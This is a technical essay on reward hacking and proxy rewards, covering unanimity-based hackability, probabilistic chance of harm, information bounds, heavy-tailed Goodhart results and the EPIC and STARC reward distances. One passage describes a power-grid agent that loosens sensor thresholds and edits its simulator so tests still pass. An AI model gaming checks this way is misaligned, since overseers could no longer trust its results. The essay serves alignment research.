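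On this view the plausible set is the owner's true preference, and the owner has no more complete preference than that. The owner then disfavours a switch between policies only when all members of the set agree that it is worse. This suggests translating Skalse and colleagues' definition as a unanimous hack, apart from the treatment of ties. When some members favour a switch and others don't, the owner's preference has a gap, but the proxy still ranks the two policies because a reward function ranks everything. Aumann showed that a single utility function can respect every ranking in an incomplete preference while filling in the gaps, though nobody can then recover the gaps from the function. If the owner instead has a definite true reward that nobody knows, a switch the members disagree about may well be a loss, and possible hackability is the better translation.

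Dubra and colleagues also show that the set of utilities is unique in a well-defined sense. For finite sets of rewards, this means that two sets produce the same unanimous ranking exactly when they have the same cone, which follows from the argument with inequalities. Adding [2, 2, 1] to the attic and bedroom rewards therefore doesn't change the owner's preferences, or whether a proxy is possibly hackable or unanimously hackable. But it does change whether [2, 2, 1] is hackable for every member, since that proxy is now equivalent to a member. This is a good reason to distrust the middle definition, because its result depends on how the same preferences are listed. If the plausible set is the whole cone without the trivial reward, the middle definition agrees with unanimity, unless the members conflict completely.

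The same mathematics covers groups. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions economic examples in which the decision maker consists of several agents, each with a utility function. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) cites a version of Harsanyi's theorem for people whose own preferences are incomplete. For the household, that would mean pooling the residents' sets.

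Bewley's 1986 model has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and one option is better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution. For the robot, the set represents doubt about what its actions will lead to. The argument about cones does not transfer directly, because the same policy has different visit counts under different transition probabilities. But the gradient argument in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* offers a partial substitute. If a small change in action probabilities raises the return in the learned simulation and lowers it in every plausible environment, training can be misled in all of them at once. By Gordan's theorem, a policy offers no such change exactly when the simulation's gradient there is a non-negative combination of the environments' gradients, or when no direction lowers the return in every environment.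 To exclude these hacks, one of the two conditions has to hold at every policy in the interior of the policy set, and the weights may differ from policy to policy.

### Is unanimity too lax?

If the plausible set contains a reward R and its negative, any policy change that lowers the return under one raises it under the other, so no change is a unanimous hack and every proxy passes. The middle definition accepts only R and −R as proxies, and possible hackability rejects every non-trivial proxy. An objector would say that the unanimous definition is not a useful test here, because it rules out no proxy.

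The problem appears before the rewards in the set are exact opposites. The next table gives the share of all proxy directions in the two-state environment that are not unanimously hackable.

| Plausible set | Angle between the members | Share of directions that escape |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 4° | 1.1% |
| A and B | 156° | 43% |
| A and −A | 180° | 100% |

The more the members of the set disagree, the easier it is for a proxy to pass. The jump at the end happens because two exactly opposite rewards can never both decrease, whatever the proxy is.

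Worse, a single opposing member can disable the test for a large set. Suppose we add −[3, 1, 1], the negative of the attic reward, to the attic, bedroom and kitchen rewards. The other three rewards all favor clean rooms, but the proxy [−1, −1, −1], which is highest when the robot does nothing, now passes. A small change to the definition fixes this case. A switch would count as a hack if it raises the proxy return and lowers at least one member's return without raising any other member's. Suppose the robot cleans the attic half the time and the other two rooms three quarters of the time, and then switches to cleaning only the attic. The attic return stays at 3, so the return of its negative stays at −3, while the bedroom and kitchen returns both fall from 3.5 to 1. The proxy return rises from −2 to −1, so the switch is a hack under the revised definition.

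The repair fails when one member opposes the others collectively. Suppose a lodger wants the robot to stay out of every room, so his reward is [−1, −1, −1]. Any change that leaves all three room-lovers no better off and at least one worse off must reduce total cleaning, which makes the lodger better off. So nothing the robot does can be a hack, even under the stricter definition.

How bad this is depends on where the set of rewards came from. If the lodger is a real person, then a robot that does nothing is serving somebody, and calling its behaviour a hack means taking sides. Unanimity detects losses from which nobody gains, and there are none in this house. If the set contains guesses about one owner, the same verdict means only that the developers don't know whether she wants her house cleaned, and they would be wrong to treat it as evidence of safety. I think the objection shows that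 unanimity can't certify a proxy, but it doesn't rule out unanimity as a minimum requirement.

The impossibility returns for the attic, bedroom and kitchen rewards under the compromise of counting a switch as a hack if it hurts most of the members. A proxy that avoids every hack that hurts both the attic and bedroom members must lie in the cone of those two rewards, so it gives the kitchen reward no weight. The other two pairs rule out weight on the attic and bedroom rewards in the same way, which leaves only the trivial proxy. The argument works for any number of members with linearly independent stripped vectors, and for any threshold that requires a switch to hurt fewer than all of them.

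The theorem does need independence. Consider four members with rewards [2, 1, 1], [0, 1, 1], [1, 2, 1] and [1, 0, 1]. The first two add up to [2, 2, 2], as do the last two. Whenever the room count rises, at least one member of each pair gains, so the robot can never hurt more than half of the members by optimising the count.

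## What changes when the true reward has a probability distribution?

Counting the candidate rewards under which a change of policy does harm gives every candidate equal weight, but developers may believe that some are more likely than others. Inverse Reward Design, for example, gives each candidate a probability. Developers can then calculate the average return, or the chance that a change of policy does harm. The original theorem applies again to the average, but the chance of harm behaves differently. The calculations on scale and on the chance of harm are derived from the definitions and Theorem 1, and are not published results.

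### The average is a single reward

Return is linear in the reward, so averaging over a random reward vector R gives the return under the mean reward, E[R]. If F(π) stands for the visit counts of a policy, which aren't random in a known environment, then

E[J_R(π)] = E[R · F(π)] = E[R] · F(π).

By Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues, a non-trivial proxy is therefore unhackable in expectation on the full policy set only if it is equivalent to the mean reward or the mean reward is trivial.

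Uncertainty about the true reward therefore doesn't allow any more error in the proxy. The same theorem applies whether developers are 99% sure of one candidate or torn between a hundred, though the target differs. Requiring unanimity among a set of candidates can leave a whole cone of acceptable proxies, whereas averaging them leaves only one direction if the average is non-trivial.

The equation assumes that F(π) is unrelated to R. If the robot can ask the owner a question and act on her answer, its visit counts depend on what she wants, and the mean reward no longer determines which policy is best. The same happens if the environment is uncertain and correlated with what she wants.

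The theorem is less restrictive on a finite policy set. Suppose the robot chooses among its eight deterministic policies, the proxy is the room count, [1, 1, 1], and the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3] with probability w and [1, 1.5, 2] otherwise. The mean reward is then [1, 1.5, 2 + w]. The room count is hackable with respect to this mean only if the kitchen is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, which requires 2 + w > 2.5, or w > ½.

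This result comes from the switch from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom. The switch loses 0.5 under one candidate and gains 0.5 under the other, so the average return changes by 0.5 − w. At w = 0.3, the proxy is still possibly hackable, and the switch has a 30% chance of leaving the owner worse off, but the average return rises by 0.2. If the robot may randomise, the proxy is hackable in expectation for every w, because the average reward vector [1, 1.5, 2 + w] never points in the same direction as the proxy vector [1, 1, 1].

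### The scale of each candidate

The threshold of one half depends on the units of the two candidates because it comes from averaging them. For four common ways of rescaling both candidates, the table gives the probability of the kitchen-heavy candidate above which the room count becomes hackable in expectation.

| What the scaling fixes | Kitchen worth 2 | Kitchen worth 3 | Threshold for w |
|---|---|---|---|
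| A clean attic is worth 1 | [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1.5, 3] | 0.5 |
| A completely clean house is worth 1 | [0.22, 0.33, 0.44] | [0.18, 0.27, 0.55] | 0.55 |
| The reward vector has length 1 | [0.37, 0.56, 0.74] | [0.29, 0.43, 0.86] | 0.565 |
| The most valuable room is worth 1 | [0.5, 0.75, 1] | [0.33, 0.5, 1] | 0.6 |

At w = 0.58, the room count is hackable in expectation under the first three scalings but not under the last. The differences are small only because the candidates are similar. A candidate with large enough numbers determines the mean even if it is very improbable, so the candidates' probabilities mean little unless their scales are also specified.

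Each scaling has a drawback. Fixing the value of the attic fails if some candidate assigns the attic no value. Fixing the value of a clean house is equivalent here to fixing the gap between the best and worst policies, which depends on what the robot can do. Suppose the robot learns how to flood the kitchen, and only one candidate assigns floods a large negative value. That candidate's gap grows, so rescaling shrinks all its other values, which can change how the mean ranks policies that involve no flooding.

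For a single owner, the size of a candidate reward should reflect how much she would have at stake if it were true. You can't infer this from her rankings of policies. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to her noisy comparisons does give a scale, but it measures rewards relative to the noise in her choices. If developers fit the formula to two people and assume the same noise for both, the one who chooses more consistently gets the larger reward vector. Averaging the two vectors then gives that person more influence, even if the other cares just as much.

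### The chance of harm

The probabilities can also be used without averaging any returns. Define the *chance of harm* of a change of visit counts d as

P(R · d < 0),

the probability that the true return falls. Only the sign of R · d matters, so this number doesn't depend on how anyone scales the candidates. It also differs from the probabilistic version of hackability that Skalse and colleagues suggest, which keeps the true reward fixed.

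Two distributions over the true reward can have the same mean but different chances of harm. If the true reward is certainly [1, 1.5, 2.5], switching from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom changes nothing, so the chance of harm is zero. If it is [1, 1.5, 2] or [1, 1.5, 3] with equal probability, the mean is the same but the chance of harm is one half.

No other single reward could reproduce it either, because chances of harm, unlike returns, don't add up along a sequence of changes. Suppose the robot cleans one room each evening, and three candidates for the true reward are equally likely.

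| Candidate (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Attic → kitchen | Kitchen → bedroom | Attic → bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 2, 1] | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
| [1, 3, 2] | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 1 → 3 |
| [2, 1, 3] | 2 → 3 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| **Chance of harm** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A proxy that ranks the kitchen above the attic and the bedroom above the kitchen leads the robot from the attic to the kitchen, then to the bedroom. A supervisor who accepts any step with at most a one in three chance of harm would approve both steps, but the combined change has a two in three chance of harm. So the supervisor should compare the current policy with the original one, not only with the one before it. Comparing average returns would not reveal the problem, since every room has a mean value of 2.

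As a simple example, suppose visit counts vary in a plane and the true reward's direction is uniformly distributed within 30 degrees of the proxy's. A policy change shifts the visit counts in a direction 70 degrees anticlockwise from the proxy. The proxy return rises because this angle is less than 90 degrees. The true return falls only if the true reward is more than 90 degrees from the shift, and therefore more than 20 degrees clockwise from the proxy. This covers 10 of the 60 possible degrees, so the true return falls with probability one sixth.

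If all the candidate rewards have the same length, then by symmetry the mean reward points the same way as the proxy. The proxy is therefore not hackable in expectation, even though this change may well do harm. The harm would be mild, since for a change of length 1 and rewards of length 1, the average true gain is 0.33, and the average loss when the return falls is 0.09. The chance of harm does not reflect these sizes, and the average return does not show how often losses occur. Risk-averse training methods are meant to account for both.

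For a small chance of harm there is again an impossibility result on the full policy set, if visit counts vary in at least two dimensions. Take a non-trivial proxy and a change d at right angles to it. Any candidate that isn't also at right angles to d loses either from d or from its reverse, so one of the two changes hurts at least half of these candidates by probability. Now tilt that change very slightly towards the proxy. The proxy return rises, and the chance of harm hardly moves. If q is the total probability of candidates that are trivial or equivalent to the proxy, this construction comes as close as one likes to a chance of harm of at least (1 − q)/2. (It works when d is not at right angles to any other group of candidates with positive probability, and such a d always exists.)

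With a single true reward that isn't equivalent to the proxy, q is zero and the chance of harm can only be 0 or 1, so the result reduces to Theorem 1. With a smooth distribution, q is again zero, and no proxy can keep the chance of harm below, say, 40% for every change that raises the proxy return. But the changes that reach 40% barely raise the proxy return for their size. In the example with 30 degrees, changes within 60 degrees of the proxy never do harm, and the chance of harm rises to one half only as the angle from the proxy approaches 90 degrees.

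### A random true reward and a proxy with few bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also treat the true reward as random, but they ask how much information about it a proxy must contain to be safe. Their rewards depend only on outcomes, such as the whole future history of a power grid, not on how the agent brought them about. A policy gives a probability distribution over outcomes, which takes the place of the visit counts. The environment, the rule that links policies to outcomes, is also random. The designer fixes the proxy without seeing the environment. A highly capable agent then learns the environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

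To decide what counts as a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines.

- The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the particular environment or the particular true reward. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there.
- The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected true reward that the capable agent achieves when it optimises a reward function chosen without that information. The robot is now extremely competent but pursues an arbitrary goal, and may rearrange the world to achieve it.

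They assume that V̄ is at least zero. They pick a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second case, and call any performance below V† catastrophic. The set-up therefore includes a gap between the two baselines.

The main theorem measures what the proxy tells us about the true reward by their mutual information, I, in bits. If the designer sends the agent a message of fixed length and the agent builds the proxy from it, the message must have at least I bits. The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, and p is the largest average attainability of any outcome. The theorem states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

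I ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2),

where D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Three conditions matter most. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. The true reward is independent of the set of outcome distributions that the agent can reach. And the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward itself reveals.

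The paper's proof is easiest to follow in a simple case where each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose that one outcome in L is attainable. We can sort all outcomes at random into L groups and pick one group at random to be the attainable one. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, so the proxy needs to rank a safe outcome first in a typical group. If a random outcome is safe with probability V̄, making the top outcome of one group safe with probability V takes at least D(V ‖ V̄) bits of information. The groups have independent rewards, so information about one doesn't help with another, and the total is at least L times as many bits. In effect, the designer has to specify a safe outcome in advance for every group that might turn out to be attainable.

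Suppose the threshold is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, and p is one in a million. The bound is then about 4 million bits. One comparison between two options supplies at most one bit, so the bound requires at least 4 million comparisons, more than ten times the 300,000 in the largest experiments by Aouad and colleagues. That is a lot to collect, but it is feasible. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D grows only with the logarithm of how rare good outcomes are. For D to reach a terabyte, good outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but whether the information required is "prohibitive" depends on quantities that nobody has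 measured.

The assumption of independent rewards is also severe, because it means that the reward of one outcome tells us nothing about the reward of a similar one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known cells, with the same reward inside each cell and independent rewards across cells. The bound has the same form but uses the attainability of a cell instead of an outcome. They argue that the factor 1/p stays large, since similar outcomes should be about equally attainable in a deterministic environment. That is doubtful for broad cells. An agent may have almost no chance of producing one exact log file from a power grid but still be nearly certain to produce some log file in which the lights stay on. If a capable agent can always reach some outcome in a given cell, that cell's attainability is 1, so the factor 1/p is also 1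 and has no effect on the bound.

The grid example is more persuasive than these estimates. The proxy counts outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes raise the proxy reward and make a large blackout more likely. A designer could patch either flaw after noticing it, but would have to anticipate any others.

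A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited capability. The agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A parameter λ sets how hard the agent optimises. If the policies in the mixture sometimes differ in true return, then for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy carrying at most that much information that lets the agent do better than V₀ for some λ.

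The proof uses a proxy equal to a tiny multiple of the true reward plus random noise. Near λ = 0, the true return rises at a rate proportional to how much the true returns of the starting policies vary. The same calculation shows more generally that a little optimisation helps on average if the proxy and true returns are positively correlated across the starting policies. The theorem proves that a useful proxy exists, but it doesn't show whether a given proxy is useful or when to stop optimising.

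### Why the gap needs a link between wishes and world

The reduction to the mean shows what must be true for the two baselines to differ. The following argument uses the paper's definitions but is not from the paper. Suppose the true reward r and the environment were independent.

Let r̄ be the mean of the true reward under the prior distribution. It contains no information about the particular case, so the agent may use it as an uninformed reward function. By independence, if a policy is fixed or chosen using only the environment, its expected true reward equals its expected reward under r̄. An agent that knows the environment and optimises r̄ does at least as well under r̄ as any fixed policy in every environment, so V̄ ≥ V₀. The range for the safety threshold then contains at most one point, which makes the theorem uninformative.

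The theorem avoids this because it requires less than full independence. The true reward must be independent of the *set* of outcome distributions the agent can reach, but it may be related to *which policy leads to which distribution*. In the paper's simple case, for example, a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome, and each safe policy leads to a safe outcome, so which policy leads to which outcome depends on the designer's preferences.

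Suppose an owner wants her papers either in piles or in a drawer, with equal probability. A robot can leave the papers where they are or move them. The owner put them there, so there is a 90% chance that they are already where she wants them. A robot that leaves them alone succeeds 90% of the time without being told what she wants. A robot that optimises a reward fixed in advance, such as "papers in the drawer", succeeds half the time. If a previous tenant had left the papers there at random, leaving them alone would also succeed only half the time.

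So assuming this gap means assuming that the world already reflects what people want, and that strongly optimising an arbitrary goal would undo this. This is plausible for a house or a power grid, but less so for a task such as searching for a new drug, where a random choice is almost certainly useless.

The example also shows why the rule for breaking ties matters. A robot that is indifferent between all outcomes could leave the papers alone and succeed 90% of the time. Marklund and colleagues instead break ties by outcome, so an indifferent robot still picks one arrangement in advance and forces it.

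The link between wishes and the environment can also help the agent. Suppose the agent can update its estimate of the reward after seeing the environment, and then optimises the mean of the true reward *given that environment*. The argument about averages now holds without independence, so this agent does at least as well as any uninformed policy, with no message from the designer. The robot sees the papers in the drawer, infers that the owner probably wants them there and leaves them. But the agent must know how wishes and environments are related, which is a demanding requirement. Marklund and colleagues similarly propose that agents keep learning about preferences from feedback, questions and the environment itself.

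### Selecting on a noisy score

A separate line of work assigns probabilities to behaviours instead of reward functions. An answer drawn from a reference policy has a proxy score U = V + X, where V is its true reward and X is the error. The question is how the average true reward of answers with U above a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

The result depends on the *tails* of V and X, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The table assumes that V and X are independent.

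| True reward V | Error X | Average true reward as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps growing |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays on a plateau |
| Finite mean, much lighter tail than X | Heavy-tailed | Returns to the average of unselected answers |

The middle row comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The last row is a theorem from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), *Catastrophic Goodhart*, and it requires a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail. The theorem holds because an enormous score almost always comes from one enormous error, which carries no information about V. If the error's tail is so heavy that even high values of V make such a score no more likely, selecting for high scores does not raise V on average.

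Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't prevent this. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. That policy gives answers that score above a large number t with probability c/t. These answers add roughly c to the average proxy reward, however large t is, while the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under this policy stays close to or below its average under the reference policy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average true reward grow without bound.

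Independence is again doing much of the work. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is a standard normal variable. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V, and its tails are light. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from answers with V between −1 and 1, so selection can't push the average true reward far. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because within that range a higher V makes it much easier to pass a high threshold. Either way the gain is bounded.)

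They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for unusually high-scoring text found little that a policy could exploit. Using the best example 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits). The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

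The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell under heavy optimisation, which should not have happened if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors and the true reward are dependent, with the features that lead a reward model to overrate answers also making those answers worse. They note that the reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

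Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a stronger conclusion from theorems of this type. They distinguish a benign regime, in which optimisation stays useful, a weak regime, in which it becomes useless, and a strong regime, in which it does harm. The strong regime arises when the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the goal's. They argue that this regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. Nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm, so they call for a limit on it.

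As Maier and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems behind this cover particular families of distributions. Having many unconstrained aspects doesn't by itself produce a heavy tail, since a sum of many small independent errors tends to be close to normal, which is the favourable case in the table. Their argument is stronger if the errors depend on the true reward, because then even light tails don't protect against the problem.

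## Can a distance between reward functions fix the size of the set?

A probability distribution over true rewards requires a weight for every candidate. Developers could instead describe their uncertainty with a single number, the maximum possible distance between the proxy and the true reward. The plausible set would then contain every reward function within that distance of the proxy. But the obvious way to measure the distance doesn't work.

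One way to measure the distance between two reward functions is to write them as lists of numbers and take the Euclidean distance between the lists. In the two-state environment, reward A is the list (0, 3, 2, 1), for staying in state 0, moving from 0 to 1, moving back and staying in state 1. Potential shaping turns A into (0.5, 4.5, 0.5, 0.5), which gives every policy the same return as A does. These two lists are 2.24 apart, while A and C, which form a hackable pair, are only 2.14 apart. Scale also distorts the distance. Ten times A ranks policies exactly as A does but is 33.7 away from it, whereas A/100 and −A/100 rank policies in opposite orders but are only 0.07 apart. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that both errors, putting equivalent rewards far apart and very different rewards close together, can be arbitrarily large.

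Developers could instead train a policy on the learned reward and observe its behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that the policy may behave badly because of the training method, or behave well even though the reward is wrong. Suppose an owner wants a robot to wait in the garden, or failing that in the hall, and in the cellar only as a last resort. If the learned reward ranks the cellar above the hall, the robot still waits in the garden, and the mistake shows only when the garden door is locked and the robot goes to the cellar.

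### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the rewards directly, with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It takes three steps.

1. Replace each reward function with a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Let S and S′ be random states and Z a random action, drawn from distributions that the user chooses. The canonical form of R(s,a,s′) is R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,Z,S′) − R(s,Z,S′) − γR(S,Z,S′)].
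2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a *coverage distribution*, which gives the probability of sampling each transition.
3. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

In the first step, the formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′. Shaping with Φ changes these averages in a way that cancels its effect on R(s,a,s′), except for a constant, which the last term removes. With all states and actions equally likely, the average reward for leaving either state under A is 1.5, and the canonical form is (−1.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5). For the shaped version, the averages are 2.5 and 0.5, and the formula gives the same four numbers. The second step removes scale, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change a correlation.

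Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. If R₁ is the true reward and R₂ the proxy, the regret of the proxy's best policy is at most

16 · K · ‖R₁‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖₂ is the size of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches actual behaviour. For every transition, K times its coverage probability must be at least the probability that either reward's optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. With uniform coverage of a finite environment, K never needs to exceed |S|²|A|.

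The guarantee is loose. If we weight the four possible transitions equally, the EPIC distance between A and C is 0.038. The formula's upper bound on regret under A is then at least 4.5, although returns under A vary by at most 4 and A and C have the same best policy.

### STARC

Redistribution also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but EPIC doesn't remove its effect. Skalse and Abate show that redistribution alone can turn any reward function into two whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1.

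STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that avoids this problem. Each begins with a *canonicalisation function* c, which must meet three conditions:

- c is linear.
- c(R) differs from R only by potential shaping and redistribution.
- Two rewards have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in those two ways.

One such function replaces the reward for an action with how much better it is to take that action once and then follow a fixed policy than to follow the policy from the start. Another picks the shortest vector among the rewards that differ from R only by shaping and redistribution. In a deterministic environment such as the two-state one, this is the stripped vector from the geometric proof of Theorem 1. A STARC distance then divides each canonical form by its length and measures how far apart the results are. The user can choose from many measures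 of length and distance.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues define two properties that a distance d should have. It is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever policy π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁ under R₂,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

With R₁ as the true reward and R₂ as the proxy, this caps the loss from any switch that the proxy favours, as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns under the true reward. The distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some switch that doesn't lower the return under R₂ loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). A sound distance is never small when the potential loss is large, and a complete one is never large when the potential loss is small. (Completeness also requires a distance of zero between any two trivial rewards.)

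All STARC distances have both properties. The proof of soundness starts from the fact that if two standardised rewards are d apart, any policy's returns under them differ by at most Kd, for some constant K. Suppose the proxy favours π₂ over π₁. The true return of π₁ is at most Kd above its proxy return, and the true return of π₂ is at most Kd below its own, so switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most 2Kd of true return. Another constant converts this loss into a share of the gap. U is therefore a product of constants that depend on the environment and the chosen norms, but not on the two rewards.

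If two distances are both sound and complete, each is at most a constant multiple of the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues conclude that we should not expect to find a substantially better measure. Their conclusion holds if one accepts their definition of loss.

They also extend the EPIC bound from optimal policies to any switch between policies that the proxy favours, but prove that EPIC isn't sound in their sense. The bound is proportional to the size of the true reward, which may have little to do with how much policies' returns differ. In the redistribution example, the rewards of 100 and −100 are large but don't affect any policy's return. EPIC isn't complete either, because it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies in the same order. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the environment. A STARC distance between two rewards can go from zero to positive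 when the environment changes, so developers need to recalculate it for each environment.

The next table gives both distances for the two-state environment. The STARC values use its Euclidean version, which is half the straight-line distance between the two unit vectors.

| Pair | Ranking of policies | Raw distance | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and its shaped version | Same | 2.24 | 0 | 0 |
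| A and C | Nearly the same | 2.14 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| A and B | Mostly opposed | 4.24 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| A/100 and −A/100 | Opposite | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |

### Do the distances predict regret?

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent has to steer around a wall to a goal. They trained reward models on synthetic data from a known true reward, measured each model's distance from the true reward, and then trained new policies on each model. They also wrote one reward, Mirage, by hand to defeat the method. It equals the true reward except near a "mirage" state, far away behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The three distance columns use transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

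| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
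| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Learned rewards that were a small distance from the true reward produced policies with good returns, even after the experimenters moved the wall. But on data from the random policy, the Mirage reward was closer to the true reward than any learned reward was, and a policy trained on it did about as badly as one trained on the worst of them. Mirage was far from the true reward only on data that mixed expert and random actions, because the expert went around the wall and the random actions then took the agent away from the goal.

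Skalse, Motwani and colleagues ran a broader comparison on random environments with 32 states and four actions, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards. They calculated how strongly each of 223 measures correlated with the regret of optimal policies. EPIC reached 0.778, and DARD, an earlier variant that takes the dynamics into account, reached 0.782. A STARC distance based on the fixed-policy canonical form reached 0.856, or 0.873 when it summed absolute differences instead of squares. Eight of the ten best measures used that form. The choice of norm mattered more for measures based on other forms, and one combination with EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052.

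A correlation is enough for ranking reward models, but a radius has to be accurate in absolute terms. In a second experiment, with a simulated robot arm, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated the distance from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. They attribute the error to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values. The estimates put the other rewards in the expected order, but using them as a radius would make the plausible set far too large.

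### The distance as a radius

Suppose the plausible set contains every reward whose Euclidean STARC distance from the proxy is at most ε. This distance is half the straight-line distance between the unit vectors of the two stripped rewards, so it equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between them. The plausible set is therefore a cone around the proxy, containing every reward within an angle of 2 arcsin(ε).

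This conversion reveals a slip in the paper by Skalse and Abate, which uses the same distance. They write that rewards at right angles are about 0.5 apart, and that almost all pairs are close to 0.5. By their own definition, the distance at a right angle is sin 45°, or about 0.71, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to 60°. (The *square* of the distance is 0.5 at a right angle.) Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so most pairs should be close to 0.71. Their theorems still hold for every threshold below 0.5, but this only allows for errors of up to 60°, which isn't "nearly orthogonal".

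On the full policy set, with at least two dimensions of visit counts, the proxy meets the same definitions of hackability for every radius ε > 0. The set always contains the proxy and rewards that aren't equivalent to it, so the proxy is possibly hackable but neither hackable for every member nor unanimously hackable. This holds for a radius of 0.001 and a radius of 0.4, though the second is clearly more dangerous.

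Soundness implies that switching to a policy with a higher proxy return lowers the return under any member of the set by at most Uε times the gap between that member's best and worst policies. Completeness implies that, for a member at distance ε, some such switch lowers the return by at least Lε times that gap. If developers ignore reversals below a threshold, as Skalse and colleagues suggested when they defined hackability, a threshold of Uε makes the proxy safe for the whole set. The upper bound holds for any two policies, so it applies to a complete training run as well as to single steps. Measuring each loss against that member's own gap also avoids comparing the scales of different candidates.

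For the Euclidean version, U can be 2D/W, where D is the greatest distance between two points in the polytope and W is the polytope's width in its narrowest direction. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) Suppose a switch moves the visit counts a distance ℓ and doesn't lower the proxy return. Under a reward of length 1 at an angle θ of at most 90 degrees to the proxy, the return then falls by at most ℓ sin θ. Since ℓ is at most D and the gap between the best and worst returns is at least W, the loss is at most (D/W) sin θ of the gap. Sin θ is at most 2ε, so the loss is at most (2D/W)ε of the gap.

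In the two-state environment, D is 2.24 and W is 1.79, both measured in the space of the four visit counts, so U is about 2.5.

| Radius ε | Angle | Cap on the loss, as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1° | 2.5% |
| 0.035 | 4° | 8.7% |
| 0.1 | 11.5° | 25% |
| 0.25 | 29° | 60% |
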